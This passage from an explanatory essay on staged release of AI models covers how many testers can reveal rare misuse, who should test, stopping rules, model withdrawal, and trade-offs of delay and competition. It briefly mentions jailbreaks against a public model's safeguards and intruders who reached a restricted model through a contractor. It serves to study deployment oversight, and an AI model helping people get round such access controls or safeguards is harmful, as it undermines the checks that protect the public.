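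The July case is good evidence that a small release stage can reveal problems that tests miss. But those problems were faults in the model, not misuse, and OpenAI's employees are unlikely to use company accounts for things like defrauding pensioners or making fake nude images of classmates.

### How many testers would reveal a misuse?

A small trial can miss a rare misuse. Suppose a share *p* of users would try it, testers resemble later users, and the developer notices every attempt. With *n* testers, the chance of seeing at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 100,000, the chance is about 10% with 10,000 testers, and the developer needs about 300,000 testers to raise it to 95%.

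If 10,000 testers produce no cases of a particular misuse, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in 10,000 users would try it. Among 100 million later users, almost 30,000 could still try it.

If the developer notices only half of the attempts, the number of testers it needs for the same 95% chance rises to about 600,000. A tool such as Clio may need several attempts before it shows a pattern. If it needed five, the developer would have to admit about 915,000 people, which is too many for a small first stage.

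Testers may also differ from later users. Suppose one teenager in 1,000 would use an image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate, and no adult would. If a tenth of later users are teenagers, one user in 10,000 would misuse the tool this way, ten times the rate in the first example. But a trial that admits only adults would never reveal this misuse, however many people took part.

| Who would try the misuse | Testers | Chance of at least one attempt |
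|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 users of any kind | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 users of any kind | 100,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 users of any kind | 300,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 teenagers | 10,000, a tenth of them teenagers | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 teenagers | 10,000, of whom 100 are teenagers | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 teenagers | 10,000 adults | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 teenagers | 3,000 teenagers | 95% |

In this example, 3,000 teenagers would tell the developer more than a million adults.

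Even people of the right age may behave differently in a trial. Someone who has given a name, an email address and a reason for wanting access knows that the company could identify them. If this makes people a tenth as likely to try the misuse in the first example, 10,000 testers would have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. The people most determined to cause harm may not apply.

A trial without likely targets may also miss their warnings. In the school cases, girls or their friends often raised the alarm, but if a developer picks 10,000 teenagers from all over a country, few testers will have a classmate in the trial. A girl can recognise a fake of herself without using the tool, but only if she hears about the fake. Rules that forbid testers to share their results would protect her from some harm, but would also remove this source of warnings.

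### What would make a stage useful?

These examples suggest that who the testers are can matter more than how many there are. Since a developer should not recruit abusers, it could ask school counsellors, helpline staff, fraud investigators and women who have been targets of deepfakes to attempt the misuse they know about, using pictures of consenting adults. It should also include people from several countries, since users in Kenya protested about Grok at least as early as anyone in the United States.

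Developers may be tempted to choose testers who will not embarrass them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear that publishing unflattering results would end their access. The survey also says that staged release may not reveal every use. A board could widen the range of testers but could not foresee every future user.

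The developer then has to watch what happens outside its service. OpenAI could see from its logs that someone had requested a video of Robin Williams, but not that strangers were sending such videos to his daughter. The staff running a trial therefore need to follow the places where testers post and give people outside the trial an easy way to complain. Both are easier during a small trial than after a worldwide launch.

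Monitoring a staged release is of little use unless the developer has decided in advance what would make it stop. After a launch, the developer has customers to please and a schedule to keep, and it can explain away almost any single case of misuse. X's managers had been warned about Grok for months before they allowed much wider use of its image editing in December 2025.

OpenAI has such a rule for dangerous abilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also do this during development. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach that threshold for hacking. These thresholds mainly concern what a model can do, but a rule for misuse would also have to cover how people are using it.

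Such a rule has to suit the number of users at each stage. For example, a developer might decide to stop after ten confirmed sexual deepfakes of real people. If one user in 100,000 would make one, a trial with 10,000 testers would produce 0.1 cases on average and almost certainly wouldn't reach ten. At the same rate, about 1,000 people would make them among 100 million users. For serious misuse, one confirmed case should therefore be enough to pause the expansion until the developer understands what happened.

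A short stage can also end before anyone reports misuse. It took about 39 days for a journalist to warn about face-swapped pornography on Reddit, and between one and four months for adults to learn of the fakes at Westfield High School. A stage as short as Moonshot's would have ended before either happened. GPT-2's stages lasted about three months each. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that stages have no standard length and that thorough research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

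Finally, the developer needs to be able to withdraw the model if it finds misuse. It can do this completely with a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nobody can recall open weights, so anything the developer hopes to learn in time to act has to come from tests and hosted use before publication. The developer should also let trusted testers modify the model during that period, because the public will do so as soon as it can.

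### Delay, unequal access and competition

Staged release delays benefits as well as harm. While OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, people were already using the smaller ones to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry. OpenAI also had to negotiate in detail with each research partner. Adding partners would have brought in more knowledge, but Solaiman and colleagues warn that it also makes a leak more likely. The Mythos intruders, who got in through a contractor, show that the concern was sound.

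Whoever chooses the first users also decides who gets the early benefits. Large companies can afford the contracts and checks that restricted access requires, but the maintainers of the free software they depend on often cannot. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that this leaves independent maintainers to deal with flaws that other people's tools discover. In the first weeks of Glasswing, maintainers received reports faster than they could repair the flaws, which supports his argument. Governments can miss out too. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026), the forum users had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

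By September 2026, Anthropic was offering one model in two forms, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, which refused risky hacking requests or passed them to another model, while vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which had fewer restrictions. This arrangement gives everyone the ordinary benefits sooner, but small maintainers still have to pass vetting to use the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version's safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks.

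Competitors can also make a delay pointless. OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 for nine months, but researchers at Brown University published a similar model about six months into that period, in August 2019. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. How much they gain depends on how many flaws they can repair in that time.

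A developer has less reason to wait if it expects a competitor to release first. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to change its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection. This is understandable, because OpenAI's caution would prevent less harm if people could use the other system instead. But if every developer did the same, the least cautious one could lower the standard for all of them.

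Some people who have a similar model choose to hold it back. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a copy of GPT-2 in 2019 and announced that he would release it, but decided not to after talking to other researchers.
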